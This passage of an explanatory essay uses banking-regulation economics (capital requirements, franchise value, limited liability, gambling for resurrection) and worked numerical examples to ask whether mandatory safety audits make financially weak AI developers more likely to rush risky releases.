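# Whether mandatory safety requirements increase risk-taking by financially weak AI developers

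## What it means for a bank or an AI developer to be financially weak

Mandatory safety requirements oblige AI developers to pay for precautions, such as outside audits and tests, before they release a model. A developer with $120 million in cash and costs of $10 million a month can operate for a year. If a new law requires it to spend $20 million on audits and testing, it can operate for only ten months. Its managers may find the money by cutting something harmless, in which case the public gets a better-tested model. Or they may decide that ten months is too short for a careful plan and stake the remaining cash on one hurried product that will either save the company or bankrupt it. The question is whether the requirement makes the second response more likely, and by enough to matter.

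Economists have studied a similar question about banks for about fifty years. Regulators make banks fund themselves partly with their owners' money, so that the owners bear losses first. *The Relationship between Bank Capital, Risk-Taking, and Capital Regulation* (Stolz, 2002) surveys this research and describes the concern that a bank may respond to a higher requirement by choosing riskier assets, which would more than offset the requirement's benefit. The theoretical studies it covers reached contradictory results. Bank economists also use "weak", "requirement" and "risk" in senses that need adjustment before they fit an AI company.

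### A bank's balance sheet

A balance sheet lists what a bank owns and where the money for it came from. Suppose a small bank has assets of 100, with 80 in loans and 20 in government bonds. Depositors supplied 94 of the money and the owners supplied 6. The owners' 6 is the bank's capital, or equity, which absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. A capital requirement sets the minimum share of assets that capital must fund, which is 5 per cent in this example.

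| | At the start | After a loss of 4 | After a loss of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 96 | 93 |
| Deposits | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Capital | 6 | 2 | −1 |
| Capital as a share of assets | 6% | 2.1% | below zero |
| Condition | meets the rule | undercapitalised | insolvent |

If borrowers default on loans worth 4, the bank still owes its depositors 94, so the whole loss comes out of capital. The bank is then undercapitalised, meaning it has less capital than the rule requires, though it can still repay everyone. If the loss is 7 instead, the bank is insolvent, meaning it owes more than it owns.

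Capital is a source of funds, not an asset, as Farag, Harland and Nixon (2013) point out in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer. It is therefore misleading to say, as people often do, that banks "hold" capital or set it aside. The Niskanen Center's *Capital confusion* compares capital to a $30,000 down payment, which the buyer has put into the house rather than kept as cash. Likewise, the 6 in the example is already out on loan or in bonds.

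The flat 5 per cent rule is the same however risky the assets are, whereas a risk-based requirement rises with their risk. Under the international standards that Farag and colleagues describe, a bank must fund 7 per cent of its risk-weighted assets with equity of the best quality. If loans count in full and government bonds count as zero, the example bank has risk-weighted assets of 80, and its capital of 6 is 7.5 per cent of that, just enough to comply. If the bank swaps its bonds for more loans, this ratio drops to 6 per cent and the bank is in breach, although its ratio under the flat rule does not change.

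When the bank loses 7, the owners lose their 6, and the last 1 falls on the depositors or on whoever insured them. This is because of limited liability, the legal rule that owners can lose what they put into a firm but owe nothing beyond it. The owners still keep everything the bank earns above its debts. Owners with little left to lose may therefore prefer a riskier course, because part of the possible loss falls on other people. Economists call this risk-shifting.

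Capital is only part of what owners stand to lose. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, define franchise value as the present value of the profits a firm is expected to earn as a going concern, after all costs, including the cost of capital. They estimate it from the difference between a firm's market value and its replacement cost. A bank worth $520 million that would cost $500 million to replace has a franchise value of $20 million. Some of this value comes from protection against competitors, and some from the bank's own strengths, such as low running costs or knowledge of its borrowers that rivals lack.

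The owners' stake, which they lose if the firm fails, is its net assets plus its franchise value. If the example bank has a franchise value of 5, its owners' stake starts at 11 and falls to 7 after a loss of 4. After a loss of 7, the bank is insolvent on paper, but the stake is still 4 if customers have not fled, so the owners have a reason to put in new money and keep the bank open. The San Francisco Fed's *Bank Franchise as a Stabilizing Force* (2024) applies the same reasoning to the American banks that lost heavily on long-term assets when interest rates rose before the failures of 2023. Franchise value, which their financial statements left out, could offset some of those losses, and the prospect of losing it could discourage risk-taking.

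### Little capital, little cash, poor prospects

The bank that lost 4 is weak because it has little capital. A firm can also be weak because it has little cash, and the two conditions are easy to confuse.

Suppose depositors at the healthy bank in the earlier example, which has 6 of capital, ask for 40 in a single week. The bank sells its 20 of bonds at full price. It has to raise the other 20 by selling loans quickly, and buyers offer only four-fifths of their value, so it sells loans worth 25. It ends the week with 55 in loans, 54 in deposits and 1 in capital. If it had found no buyers for the loans, it would have defaulted even though its assets still exceeded its debts. Farag and colleagues call a bank in that position cash-flow insolvent, as opposed to balance-sheet insolvent. Doubts about a bank's capital can also lead depositors to withdraw their money. In *Measuring the stability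 of the banking system*, Covi and Škrinjarić (2025) of the Bank of England model how cash shortages and weak capital worsen each other. Stress tests have traditionally treated the two problems separately.

The developer with $120 million and no debts has the opposite profile to an undercapitalised bank. Its owners funded all of its assets, so its capital is 100 per cent of assets, compared with 6 per cent for the example bank. It would easily pass a bank regulator's capital test, even though it will run out of money in a year.

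A firm with ample capital and cash can still be in a poor competitive position. If it can expect only low future profits, it has a low franchise value. Between 1975 and 1992, two-thirds of American states relaxed their limits on bank branches, and from the late 1970s money market funds began to compete for savings. Demsetz and colleagues describe how such changes reduced franchise value at many banks. A capital ratio would not reflect that loss. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, treat franchise value as "intangible capital" that can substitute for tangible capital. In their model, enough competition reduces franchise value so far that banks prefer to gamble.

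These weaknesses often occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate in historical cases. American savings institutions (thrifts) lost much of their capital in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when rising interest rates cut the value of their mortgages. Over roughly the same period, competition was reducing their franchise value. Many thrifts then used insured deposits to buy junk bonds and commercial property, and it is hard to tell how much each loss contributed to this.

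An AI developer is best defined as financially weak if its survival depends on new funding or a commercial success that it may not get, regardless of its capital ratio. This includes a company with ten months of cash and one with three years of cash but no product that anyone wants, although the second has much more time to decide what to gamble on.

### Rules that put owners' money at risk and rules that spend it

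Now suppose the regulator raises the bank's requirement to 9 per cent, and the owners pay in another 4, which the bank lends out. The 4 still belongs to the owners, who will lose it only if the bank fails. They would now lose 10 of capital in a failure, up from 6. Hellmann and colleagues call this the capital-at-risk effect, and it discourages gambling.

The new capital costs the owners money, because investors could have put the 4 elsewhere. If investors want a return of 10 per cent a year and the bank's assets earn 6 per cent, the owners forgo 0.16 a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, losing 0.16 a year for ever lowers the bank's franchise value by 1.6 today. This is the franchise-value effect, which encourages gambling. On these figures the owners' stake still rises by 2.4. But Hellmann and colleagues prove that when owners give enough weight to distant profits, the loss of franchise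 value can outweigh the added capital, so even a capital requirement may make gambling more attractive.

The developer's $20 million is different because it goes to auditors and testers and does not come back. It is a compliance cost, or money a firm spends to meet a rule. If the company fails the month after paying it, the owners lose $20 million less in the failure than they would have before paying. Outside testing is familiar in AI law. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the European Union's AI Act, provides for outside bodies that test, certify and inspect to establish whether a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements.

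Like a capital requirement, a compliance requirement lowers the value of staying in business, but it doesn't restrain owners by making them put more of their own money at risk. This limits what we can learn from banks. If banks became safer after their capital requirements rose, that may be because their owners had more money at stake, which an audit rule wouldn't change. If banks became riskier, the finding is more relevant to AI developers, but only to the extent that the cost of the rule was the cause.

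Audits do have an advantage over capital requirements, however. A test can find a dangerous fault before a model reaches the public, and a regulator can make release depend on the result. Extra capital changes owners' incentives and how much they can lose, but it does not change the product itself.

### Risk to the firm and risk to everyone else

Demsetz and colleagues' broadest measure of a bank's risk is the standard deviation of its weekly stock returns over a year, so a bank whose share price swings widely counts as risky. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. That definition concerns what may happen to people outside the firm rather than the firm's own fortunes.

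In banking, the size of the swings in a bank's returns is a good but partial measure of the harm the bank may do to outsiders. Much of the harm from a bank failure consists of debts the bank cannot pay, along with the cost of any rescue and the disruption to customers. If a bank has 6 units of capital, wider swings make it more likely to lose more than 6, and others bear any loss beyond that.

The variability of a developer's returns is less closely tied to the danger it poses to outsiders in AI than in banking. A developer that spends its last money on an unproven tool for designing furniture may make a fortune or go bankrupt without endangering anyone. Another may earn a steady subscription income from a model that it never tested for misuse, and pose a larger danger to outsiders. A finding that weak banks chose more variable returns therefore applies to AI safety only if the commercially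 riskier choice is also the more dangerous one. This seems plausible for a rushed release that skips testing, but it may be false for a bold bet on a new market.

Even within banking, a researcher who looks only at how risky banks' loans are can miss differences in how safe the banks are. Demsetz and colleagues found that banks with high franchise value were about as inclined as other banks to hold risky loans, but were safer because they had more capital and spread their lending more widely.

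### What the claim requires

Researchers can fairly easily show that weak firms take more risk than strong ones. In a sample of more than 100 American bank holding companies from 1986 to 1994, Demsetz and colleagues found that those with low franchise value were riskier in every year except 1989, when the two groups were about level. This supports the idea that owners with little to lose are less careful, but it is not evidence that a requirement makes them even less careful, since the weak companies might have been riskier under any rules or none.

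The claim about AI developers is true only if a safety requirement makes a weak developer more likely to cause serious harm than it would otherwise have been. No company can be observed both with and without the requirement, so a researcher has to compare it with similar companies. Suppose that, before a law passes, weak developers have a 10 per cent chance each year of a seriously harmful release, and strong developers 4 per cent. That six-point gap existed before the law, so it is not evidence of the law's effect. If the figure for weak developers then rises to 12 per cent, while similar weak developers not covered by the law stay at 10, the two extra points are evidence that the law increased the risk. The researcher still has to check which companies are left, because a costly rule may bankrupt the most reckless developers first, and the average could then improve even if every survivor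 had become more reckless.

This claim is easy to confuse with a weaker one, that the requirement leads developers to gamble more. Stolz separates two effects of a capital requirement on a bank's chance of failing: the thicker buffer lowers it, and any move into riskier assets raises it. A safety requirement for AI developers also has two effects. The 12 per cent might be the original 10, less 3 for faults that the audits caught, plus 5 for gambles that the cost provoked. If the gambles had added only 1, the figure would have been 8, and the law would have made the public safer even though the economists' suspicion about incentives was correct.

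## Why owners of a weak firm can gain from risk, and how a requirement changes the gain

The number of gambles a safety law causes depends on how close developers already were to gambling. The following example shows how to calculate it. The figures are invented, and sums of money are in millions of dollars.

### A developer choosing between care and haste

Suppose a developer has a new model almost ready. If it finishes its tests, the release causes no harm and the owners keep their stake, S. If it skips the tests, it reaches the market before a rival and the owners earn an extra g = 10. But releasing without the tests has a probability q = 5 per cent of causing harm of 1,000. The claims for damages would then bankrupt the company, and the owners would lose both S and the extra 10, but limited liability would protect them from having to pay the remaining damages.

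Owners who care only about the average result choose haste when

(1 − q)(S + g) > S, or equivalently when S < g(1 − q)/q.

With these numbers, haste gives owners a 95 per cent chance of gaining 10, an expected gain of 9.5, and a 5 per cent chance of losing their stake, S. The threshold is therefore a stake of 10 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 190, below which owners choose haste. Owners with a stake of 200 face an expected loss of 10, slightly more than the expected gain, so they are careful. The expected harm is 50, so owners who had to pay for all of it would never choose haste.

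| Situation | Stake | Average result if careful | Average result if hasty | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak firm, no requirement | 200 | 200 | 199.5 | careful |
| Weak firm, compliance cost of 15 | 185 | 185 | 185.25 | hasty |
| Weak firm, 20 of new owners' money | 218 | 218 | 216.6 | careful |
| Strong firm, no requirement | 1,000 | 1,000 | 959.5 | careful |
| Strong firm, compliance cost of 15 | 985 | 985 | 945.25 | careful |

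The weak firm pays the compliance cost of 15 whichever way it releases the model, so the cost does not make a hasty release more profitable. It changes the decision only by leaving the owners with less to lose. New money from the owners gives them more to lose. It has a carrying cost of 2, the returns they could have earned elsewhere, but it still raises their stake by 18. The carrying cost would have to exceed 20 before the new money made a hasty release more attractive. The strong firm would lose 40.5 on average by releasing hastily, and the compliance cost reduces that loss only to 39.75.

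The cost changes the behaviour only of firms with stakes between 190 and 205, because weaker firms were already hasty and stronger ones stay careful. If 100 developers had stakes spread evenly from 0 to 1,000, the law would make one or two of them hasty, in addition to the 19 that would have been hasty without it. But real developers can choose among many degrees of haste, so a cost might also make a hasty firm hastier.

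The owners may not bear the whole cost of 15. If the rule also covers the firm's competitors, and customers pay half of the cost through higher prices, the weak firm's stake falls only to 192.5 and the firm stays careful.

The example has also ignored any benefit from the audit. Suppose the audit catches half of the dangerous faults, so that q falls to 2.5 per cent. The expected harm from a firm that was already hasty then falls from 50 to 25. But haste is also less likely to ruin the owners, so the threshold rises to 390 and more firms become hasty. About 40 of the 100 developers would be hasty, up from 19 before the law, and total expected harm would rise from 950 to roughly 1,000. Other numbers would give a better result, but halving the danger of each hasty release does not necessarily halve the total harm.

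### Limited liability as an option

Economists first worked out this logic for companies that borrow. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in Stolz's summary, showed that owners have an incentive to promise lenders a safe investment, borrow at a low interest rate, and then switch to a riskier investment. This works only if the lenders can't see or prevent the switch. Fully informed lenders would charge a rate that reflected the true risk, and the owners would gain nothing. Deposit insurance weakens this check on banks, because insured depositors get their money back whatever the bank does and so have no reason to watch it.

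The owners' position resembles a call option, which is a right to buy something at a fixed price. The holder buys if the thing turns out to be worth more than that price and otherwise walks away. Owners likewise keep whatever the firm's assets are worth above its debts, and walk away if the assets are worth less. Merton (1977) analyzed the same arrangement from the insurer's side, treating deposit insurance as a put option, a right to sell at a fixed price, because a failing bank can in effect hand its assets to the insurer in return for full payment of its depositors. Both kinds of option are worth more when the value of the assets varies more.

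The example bank from the previous section had assets of 100, deposits of 94 and capital of 6. Suppose it swaps its assets for others that are equally likely to end up worth 112 or 88. Their average value is still 100, but the owners now receive either 18 or nothing, which averages 9, or 3 more than their original 6. The insurer pays either nothing or 6, which averages 3, so the owners' entire gain comes from the insurer. The gain would disappear if the insurer charged 3 for covering the riskier assets, but it remains if every bank is charged the same premium.

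### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

The victims of an accident are worse off than lenders, because they never agreed to bear the risk and cannot charge for it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed judgment-proof injurers, who have too few assets to pay for the harm they may cause. An injurer with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that brings liability of $100,000 as if it cost only $30,000. Such injurers therefore take too little care and engage in too much dangerous activity. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

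In his model, an injurer that spends x on care causes an accident with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. If the harm is L, the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. Under strict liability, the injurer must pay for any accident it causes, however careful it was. If its assets, y, are less than L and it cares only about its average cost, it will minimise x + p(x)y. Below some level of assets it takes no care, and above that level its care rises with its assets.

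Under a negligence rule, an injurer pays only if it fell short of a legal standard of care. Meeting the standard removes its liability, which is a stronger incentive than making an accident less likely. Some injurers therefore take proper care even though they could not pay for the harm. Those with very few assets still ignore the standard.

A fixed compliance cost can therefore reduce care under either rule, because it uses up assets. The reduction is gradual under strict liability, but under negligence a firm with barely enough assets to make meeting the standard worthwhile may stop trying to meet it.

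Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money, and concluded that negligence produces more care than strict liability. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* argues that the ranking reverses when care costs money. Under strict liability, a firm bankrupted by an accident would have lost the money anyway, so spending it on care costs the owners less. Since audits and tests cost money, Shavell's case for negligence may not apply to AI developers. His more basic point, that injurers ignore harm they could never pay for, does not depend on his assumption about care.

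A judgment-proof firm may still be careful, because it may have valuable future profits to lose, while Shavell's injurer has only its assets to lose. If the weak developer's stake of 200 consists of 40 in cash and 160 in franchise value, victims could collect only 40, but the owners would lose 200 if the company closed. As in the worked example, the owners would therefore be careful before bearing the compliance cost.

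*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) distinguishes an injurer's insolvency from the chance that the injurer escapes detection, two problems that economists had often treated as one. The distinction matters because extra capital does little to deter a firm that expects nobody to trace the harm to it.

### Why bank models disagree about flat capital requirements

Koehn and Santomero (1980) modelled a bank run by an owner who dislikes risk but accepts some of it for a higher return. Stolz describes how a flat capital requirement can lead this owner to choose riskier assets. Suppose a bank has capital of 5 and deposits of 95, and its assets earn 3.5 per cent while its deposits cost 3 per cent. It makes 0.65 a year, a return of 13 per cent on capital. If a new rule forces it to replace 5 of deposits with capital, its profit rises to 0.80, but its return falls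 to 8 per cent because its capital is now 10. To get back to 13 per cent, it would need assets that earn 4 per cent, which are usually riskier.

In their model, how far owners move towards riskier assets depends on how much they dislike risk. Very cautious owners move only a little, so the extra capital makes their banks less likely to fail. Owners who are more comfortable with risk may move so far that their banks become more likely to fail. The average effect is therefore uncertain, but the gap between the safest and riskiest banks widens. Kim and Santomero (1988), using the same approach, found that a risk-based requirement could cap the chance of insolvency. The regulator would have to set the risk weights according to the assets' expected returns and how those returns move together, but would not need to know how cautious each owner was.

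These portfolio models leave out limited liability, which is the main criticism of them according to *Three essays on banking* (Vlahu, 2011). Keeley and Furlong (1990) objected that a bank in such a model can borrow as much as it likes at a fixed, risk-free rate, which rules out bankruptcy, so its owners can never leave losses to anyone else.

Furlong and Keeley (1989) used the option approach and concluded that more capital weakens the incentive to take risk. The earlier gamble between 112 and 88 shows why. With capital of 6, the owners gained 3 on average. If the same bank has capital of 10 and deposits of 90, the owners receive 22 or nothing, an average of 11, so they gain only 1. With capital of 12, they gain nothing because their capital covers the worst loss.

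Other economists had used the same approach to argue that a capital requirement would not change a bank's choice of assets. If risk has no drawback for the owners, they will gamble for a gain of 1 just as they would for a gain of 3. A requirement can change their choice only if gambling also has a drawback, such as a lower average return or lost franchise value, that could outweigh the smaller gain.

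Some models that include limited liability still find that a higher requirement can increase risk. Gennotte and Pyle (1991) assumed that a bank's best lending opportunities run out, so each additional loan earns less. In their model, a bank facing a higher requirement may shrink and choose riskier assets, and may become more likely to fail. Even then, as Stolz notes, the expected cost to the deposit insurer is generally lower, because the owners absorb more of any loss. Keeton (1988) also included the insurance option in a simpler model and found that a higher requirement could well increase the risk of a bank's assets.

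These models differ mainly in why owners take risk. If owners bear all their own losses and want a higher return, a limit on borrowing may lead them to seek it in riskier assets. If they take risk because others bear part of the loss, more capital makes risk less attractive. The cost of an audit does not limit how much a developer can borrow, so Koehn and Santomero's result gives little support to the claim about AI developers. The option models are more relevant because that cost reduces what the owners have at stake.

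### Franchise value as a brake

Most of the option models cover a single period, after which the bank closes, so they leave out franchise value. Hellmann and colleagues report that Keeley (1990) found a direct relationship between reforms that increased competition, falling franchise value and a rise in bank failures in the United States in the 1980s.

Hellmann and colleagues also worked out exactly when a capital requirement backfires. Suppose a prudent investment returns 6 per cent, while a gamble returns 10 per cent nine times in ten and otherwise bankrupts the bank. One more unit of capital is worth 1.06 to the owners if they invest it prudently, and 0.9 × 1.10 = 0.99 on average if they gamble with it. The extra unit therefore makes gambling less attractive by 0.07, relative to investing prudently.

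But at the cost of capital and discount rate used in the previous section, each extra unit also lowers the bank's franchise value by 0.40. The gamble has a one-in-ten chance of destroying that franchise value, so the expected loss from gambling falls by 0.04. This is less than 0.07, so the requirement still discourages gambling. If the owners discount the future at 5 per cent instead of 10, franchise value falls by 0.80 and the expected loss from gambling falls by 0.08. This is more than 0.07, so the requirement encourages gambling.

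In general, the loss of franchise value outweighs the added capital when

(1 − θ)(ρ − α) × δ/(1 − δ) > α − θγ.

Here θ is the probability that the gamble succeeds, γ is its return if it does, α is the prudent return, and ρ is the cost of capital. γ, α and ρ include the original investment, so 6 per cent is written as 1.06. δ is what the owners would pay today to receive 1 next year. The requirement is therefore more likely to increase risk-taking when capital is expensive and owners are patient.

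But patient owners are also the least inclined to gamble, because they lose the most by giving up future profits. The condition determines whether a requirement makes gambling more attractive, and an owner may still be far from choosing to gamble. Hellmann and colleagues assume for most of their paper that banks are short-sighted enough for capital to reduce gambling.

A compliance cost is simpler to analyse because it adds no capital at risk. An audit bill of 1.5 a year, discounted at 10 per cent, has a present value of 15, the same as in the worked example. If the owners bear the whole bill, the value of their stake falls however patient they are.

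A requirement can also raise profits. One of the essays in Schliephake's *Four Essays on Capital Regulation of Banks* (2013), written with Roland Kirstein, shows that a capital requirement can soften competition between banks. A bank that undercuts its rivals attracts more borrowers, but needs more capital to lend to them. If raising capital quickly is expensive enough, banks stop undercutting one another, interest rates on loans rise and profits may increase. Higher profits would add to franchise value and make gambling less attractive. This effect depends on a small number of banks competing for the same borrowers and on a rule that limits how fast each can expand, so an audit whose cost does not grow with sales would not produce it.

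### Losses too large for capital to deter

The strong developer in the worked example was careful by a wide margin only because the disaster was fairly likely. Suppose the disaster is ten times rarer and ten times larger, so haste has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing harm of 10,000. The expected harm is still 50, but the threshold rises from 190 to 1,990. The firm with a stake of 1,000 now gains from haste, and its owners receive 1,004.95 on average. They can't lose more than their stake, so the disaster's larger size makes no difference to them, while its lower probability makes haste safer for them. Adding 20 to the stake would not change their decision.

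*Capital Regulation and Tail Risk* (Perotti, Ratnovski and Vlahu, 2011) examines the same problem in banks. Tail risk is a small chance of a very large loss, such as a bank may face if it concentrates its lending on an inflated housing market. In the paper's model, a bank chooses between two projects. For each 1 invested, the safe project always returns 1.03. The risky project has a 50 per cent chance of returning 1.14, a 49 per cent chance of returning 0.92 and a 1 per cent chance of returning nothing. On average, the risky project returns 0.0092 less than the safe one.

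The owners may still prefer the risky project, because if the bank loses everything, someone else has to cover its deposits. If capital is a share c of the bank's assets, the unpaid deposits are a share 1 − c. With a 1 per cent chance of total loss, the risky project benefits the owners when 0.01 × (1 − c) is greater than 0.0092, which means that capital is below 8 per cent of assets.

Perotti and colleagues then increase the probability of total loss while keeping the project's average return the same. When that probability is 1.1 per cent, the bank needs capital of 16.4 per cent to prefer the safe project. At 2 per cent, it needs capital of 54 per cent, which they consider implausible in practice. They conclude that regulators should not rely on capital alone to control this kind of risk, and should either prohibit extreme bets or make them more expensive in advance.

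These figures are illustrations, not estimates from real banks, and they are extreme partly because the two projects have almost the same average return. If the risky project returned 0.0184 less on average, twice the original gap, a 2 per cent chance of total loss would require capital of only 8 per cent. In the main model, the bank also has no future profits to protect. When Perotti and colleagues add them, the bank takes less risk, but their general conclusions stay the same.

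In the same model, a bank with more capital sometimes takes more risk. Suppose the minimum capital ratio is 8 per cent, and a bank that falls below it must either close or raise new capital at a high cost. If a bank with 12 per cent capital chooses the risky project and gets back only 0.92 of what it invested, its ratio drops to about 4 per cent. The cost of raising new capital may be enough to keep it in the safe project. A bank that starts with 16 per cent would still have nearly 9 per cent after the same loss, so it wouldn't need to raise more. The risky project could also lose everything, but if the chance of that is 2 per cent, 16 per cent capital is far too little to deter the owners, and they choose the risky project. Perotti and colleagues therefore suggest that supervisors pay special attention to banks with unusually large amounts of capital.

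### Banks that already choose to hold capital

Many banks hold more capital than the rules require. Haufler and Lülfesmann (2022), in *Voluntary Equity, Project Risk, and Capital Requirements*, cite research on American banks in the 1990s, whose capital came to exceed the minimum by as much as 75 per cent on average. They attribute the extra capital to the losses that the people who run a bank suffer if it fails. They cite estimates that two-thirds of chief executives whose companies go bankrupt leave the executive job market, with a median loss of $7 million.

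In their model, extra capital can help a bank survive a failed project, which spares its managers this cost. But if the bank still fails, the extra capital makes its owners absorb losses that the deposit insurer would otherwise have covered. A bank chooses to hold capital only if the protection is worth more to it than these losses plus the extra expense of raising money from owners.

Such a bank wants more capital for a risky project than for a safe one, because the risky project is more likely to fail. Suppose it would choose 8 per cent capital for the safe project and 12 per cent for the risky one. If the regulator now requires 12 per cent, the safe project becomes less profitable, because the bank must fund it with more capital than it wants. The risky project is just as profitable as before, so a bank that only slightly preferred the safe project will switch to the risky one.

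If the managers lose little when the bank fails, the bank chooses to hold no capital. A capital requirement then mainly forces the owners to bear more of any loss, which makes the safe project more attractive. Haufler and Lülfesmann conclude that the usual argument for capital requirements holds only for banks that have no private reason to hold capital.

A bank that switches to the risky project may still become less likely to fail if its additional capital more than offsets the added risk. In the model, the banks that switch are of middling ability, not the weakest, and they switch because a larger buffer suits a riskier project. Paying for an audit provides no such buffer, so this argument applies to rules that make AI developers hold capital but not to those that make them pay for tests.

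## How the need to rebuild capital can push weak banks towards risk

Most of the option models cover only one period, but a real bank that survives has to meet the capital requirement again next year. If it expects to fall short, it has an extra reason to take risk now, because a successful gamble would leave it with more capital than careful lending would.

### A requirement that binds next year

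*Do capital adequacy requirements reduce risks in banking?* (Blum, 1999) makes this argument using a model with three dates, which *Capital Regulation and Bank Risk Taking* (Silva, 2007) restates. At the first date, a bank collects insured deposits and chooses how risky its assets will be. Assets that promise more are less likely to pay. In Silva's numerical example, assets that promise 1.5 for each 1 invested pay 75 per cent of the time and otherwise return nothing, so they return 1.125 on average. Assets that promise 2 pay half the time, so they return only 1 on average. If the assets fail, the bank closes. If they pay, the bank keeps the profit as capital, which is its only way to get more, and lends again at the second date at a known return.

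A capital requirement that applies at the second date makes each unit of capital more valuable to a bank that is short of it. In an invented example, loans will earn 10 per cent next year, and depositors will supply up to 100 at 4 per cent interest. Without a requirement, the bank can use all 100 of deposits however little capital it has, so an extra 1 of capital is worth only the 1.10 that borrowers repay when the bank lends it. If the bank must fund 8 per cent of its loans with capital, an extra 1 of capital allows it to lend 12.5, of which 11.5 comes from depositors. Borrowers repay 13.75 and depositors receive 11.96, so the extra 1 of capital is worth 1.79.

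This year, careful lending would leave the bank with capital of 5 for certain. Risky lending would have a 70 per cent chance of leaving it with capital of 8 and a 30 per cent chance of closing it.

| Value to the owners | No requirement next year | 8 per cent requirement next year |
|---|---|---|
| Careful lending | 11.5 | 8.95 |
| Risky lending, if it succeeds | 14.8 | 14.32 |
| Risky lending, on average | 10.36 | 10.02 |
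| Choice | careful | risky |

The requirement makes the bank less profitable next year, so the owners would lose only 8.95 in a failure instead of 11.5. This franchise-value effect alone would not have changed their decision, because their expected loss of 2.69 would still have been more than their expected gain of 2.31. But the requirement also raises the value of the extra 3 of capital from 3.3 to 5.37. That increases the expected gain to 3.76, which makes the risky choice better for the owners.

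If investors would supply new capital next year for an ordinary return of 10 per cent, the careful bank would raise about 3.7, use all 100 of its deposits, and be worth 11.5 to its existing owners, as if there were no requirement. It would have no reason to gamble. Blum's argument therefore depends on new equity being too expensive to raise.

A weak developer could be in a similar position without any capital requirement. Suppose a careful plan would leave it with $15 million next year, when a new law will require it to pay $20 million for tests before it releases anything. If no investor will supply the other $5 million, the developer will have to close under the careful plan, so a riskier plan with even a small chance of leaving it with $20 million looks better. Economists call choosing the riskier plan gambling for resurrection, which is risk-shifting by a firm that will probably fail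 unless an unlikely bet succeeds.

### A requirement that applies at once

Blum also found that a requirement reduces risk-taking if it limits what the bank can lend this year. The bank can then put less of its depositors' money into the gamble, so it gains less from a success and chooses safer assets. He found that as a requirement that applies only next year gets tighter, risk first rises and then falls, but never below the level an unregulated bank would choose.

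Regulators usually set the same requirement for every year, so both effects operate together. Silva calculated how high the requirement must be to restrict the bank in each year. In her numerical example, and for any bank that starts with little enough capital, a rising requirement restricts this year's lending first, so the bank takes less risk than it would without regulation. Once the requirement also restricts next year's lending, risk starts to rise again. If the requirement keeps rising, risk eventually returns to the level that gives the highest average return, which is the best level for society if bank failures have no wider costs.

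For some well-capitalised banks the order might be reversed, with a rising capital requirement increasing risk before reducing it. These banks would reach the best level of risk only at a requirement of 100 per cent, when all the money they lend is their owners'.

A constant requirement can therefore make a bank safer than it would be without regulation, but Silva points out that the requirement may have to be very high, which reduces lending. A bank with capital of 6 can lend 75 under an 8 per cent requirement, but only 12 under a 50 per cent requirement. Silva's results are more encouraging about banks with little capital than about those with plenty, but she assumes that every bank complies, so her results don't apply to a bank that is already undercapitalised.

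*Intertemporal effects of capital requirements on risk taking behavior of banks* (Hambusch, Shaffer and Finnoff, 2009) extends Blum's model by letting banks pay dividends, and timing matters even more in this version. An existing bank that expects a requirement next year takes more risk this year, and even a complete ban on funding loans with deposits next year would not make it safer than an unregulated bank. A new bank that faces the requirement from the start can become safer, and under some conditions it takes no more risk than is best for society.

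Hambusch and colleagues infer that a regulator would do better to introduce a capital requirement without warning, though they accept that this is unrealistic. They also suggest that the effect may help explain bank failures around the time of the first international capital standards in 1988, but don't test this against data. The bank in their model can add to its capital only by keeping profits, so it can't use the notice period to raise money from investors, as a real bank might.

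### A bank that chooses again every year

In *The Impact of Capital-Based Regulation on Bank Risk-Taking*, Calem and Rob (1997) modelled a bank that makes a new choice every year for as long as it survives. This let them compare banks with different amounts of capital under the same rules. They later published the work in the *Journal of Financial Intermediation* (Calem and Rob, 1999).

The bank's total assets are always 1. It starts the year with capital C and deposits 1 − C, then puts a share R of its assets into risky loans and the rest into a safe asset. At the end of the year, after paying its depositors, it has

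z = x(1 − R) + y(1 − u)R − r(1 − C).

Here x is the return on the safe asset, y is the promised return on the risky loans, u is the fraction of those loans that the bank loses, and r is the cost of deposits, including the insurance premium. As before, these returns include the original investment.

If z is at least the required capital, C*, the owners take the excess as a dividend and the bank starts the next year with C*. If z is positive but less than C*, the owners receive nothing and the bank starts the next year undercapitalised. If z is zero or less, the bank closes and the deposit insurer covers the shortfall.

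The value function, V(C), is what a bank with capital C is worth to its owners if it always makes the best choice for them:

V(C) = the maximum over R of { E[z − C*; z ≥ C*] + δV(C*) × Pr[z ≥ C*] + δE[V(z); 0 < z < C*] }.

Pr is a probability, E is an average that counts only the outcomes after the semicolon, and δ again converts next year's value into today's. The terms in the braces are this year's expected dividend, the value of starting next year with full capital, and the value of starting it undercapitalised. The last two are weighted by their probabilities. Because of limited liability, failure adds nothing to the total, however large the loss. V appears on both sides because the bank's value today depends on its value next year, so Calem and Rob solved the equation by computer.

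Calem and Rob based the inputs mainly on data from 1984 to 1993. They estimated the cost of deposits from American banks that had at least $300 million in assets and capital of at least 6 per cent at the end of 1984. Deposits cost these banks 5 per cent a year on average, while the safe asset, six-month Treasury bills, earned 6 per cent. In the main version, the risky loans carry an interest rate of 11.3 per cent, in line with low-rated bonds. To estimate losses, they simulated 10,000 outcomes for a portfolio of 100 loans, each with an 8 per cent chance of default. After losses, the risky loans return 6.2 per cent on average, only slightly more than Treasury bills. The required capital is 6 per cent, the American standard before 1988.

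In this version, a bank with total assets of 100 and capital of 6 puts 40 into risky loans. If it loses none of the loans, it has 9.42 left after paying its depositors, so the owners take 3.42 and the bank keeps 6. If it loses a tenth of them, it has 4.97 left and is undercapitalised. If it loses a quarter, it is insolvent, and the insurer pays 1.71.

### Risk falls and then rises as capital increases

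The relation between capital and risk in the simulations is roughly U-shaped. Banks with very little capital put everything into risky loans. Above a certain level of capital, the share they put into risky loans drops sharply, then rises again as they approach the required 6 per cent.

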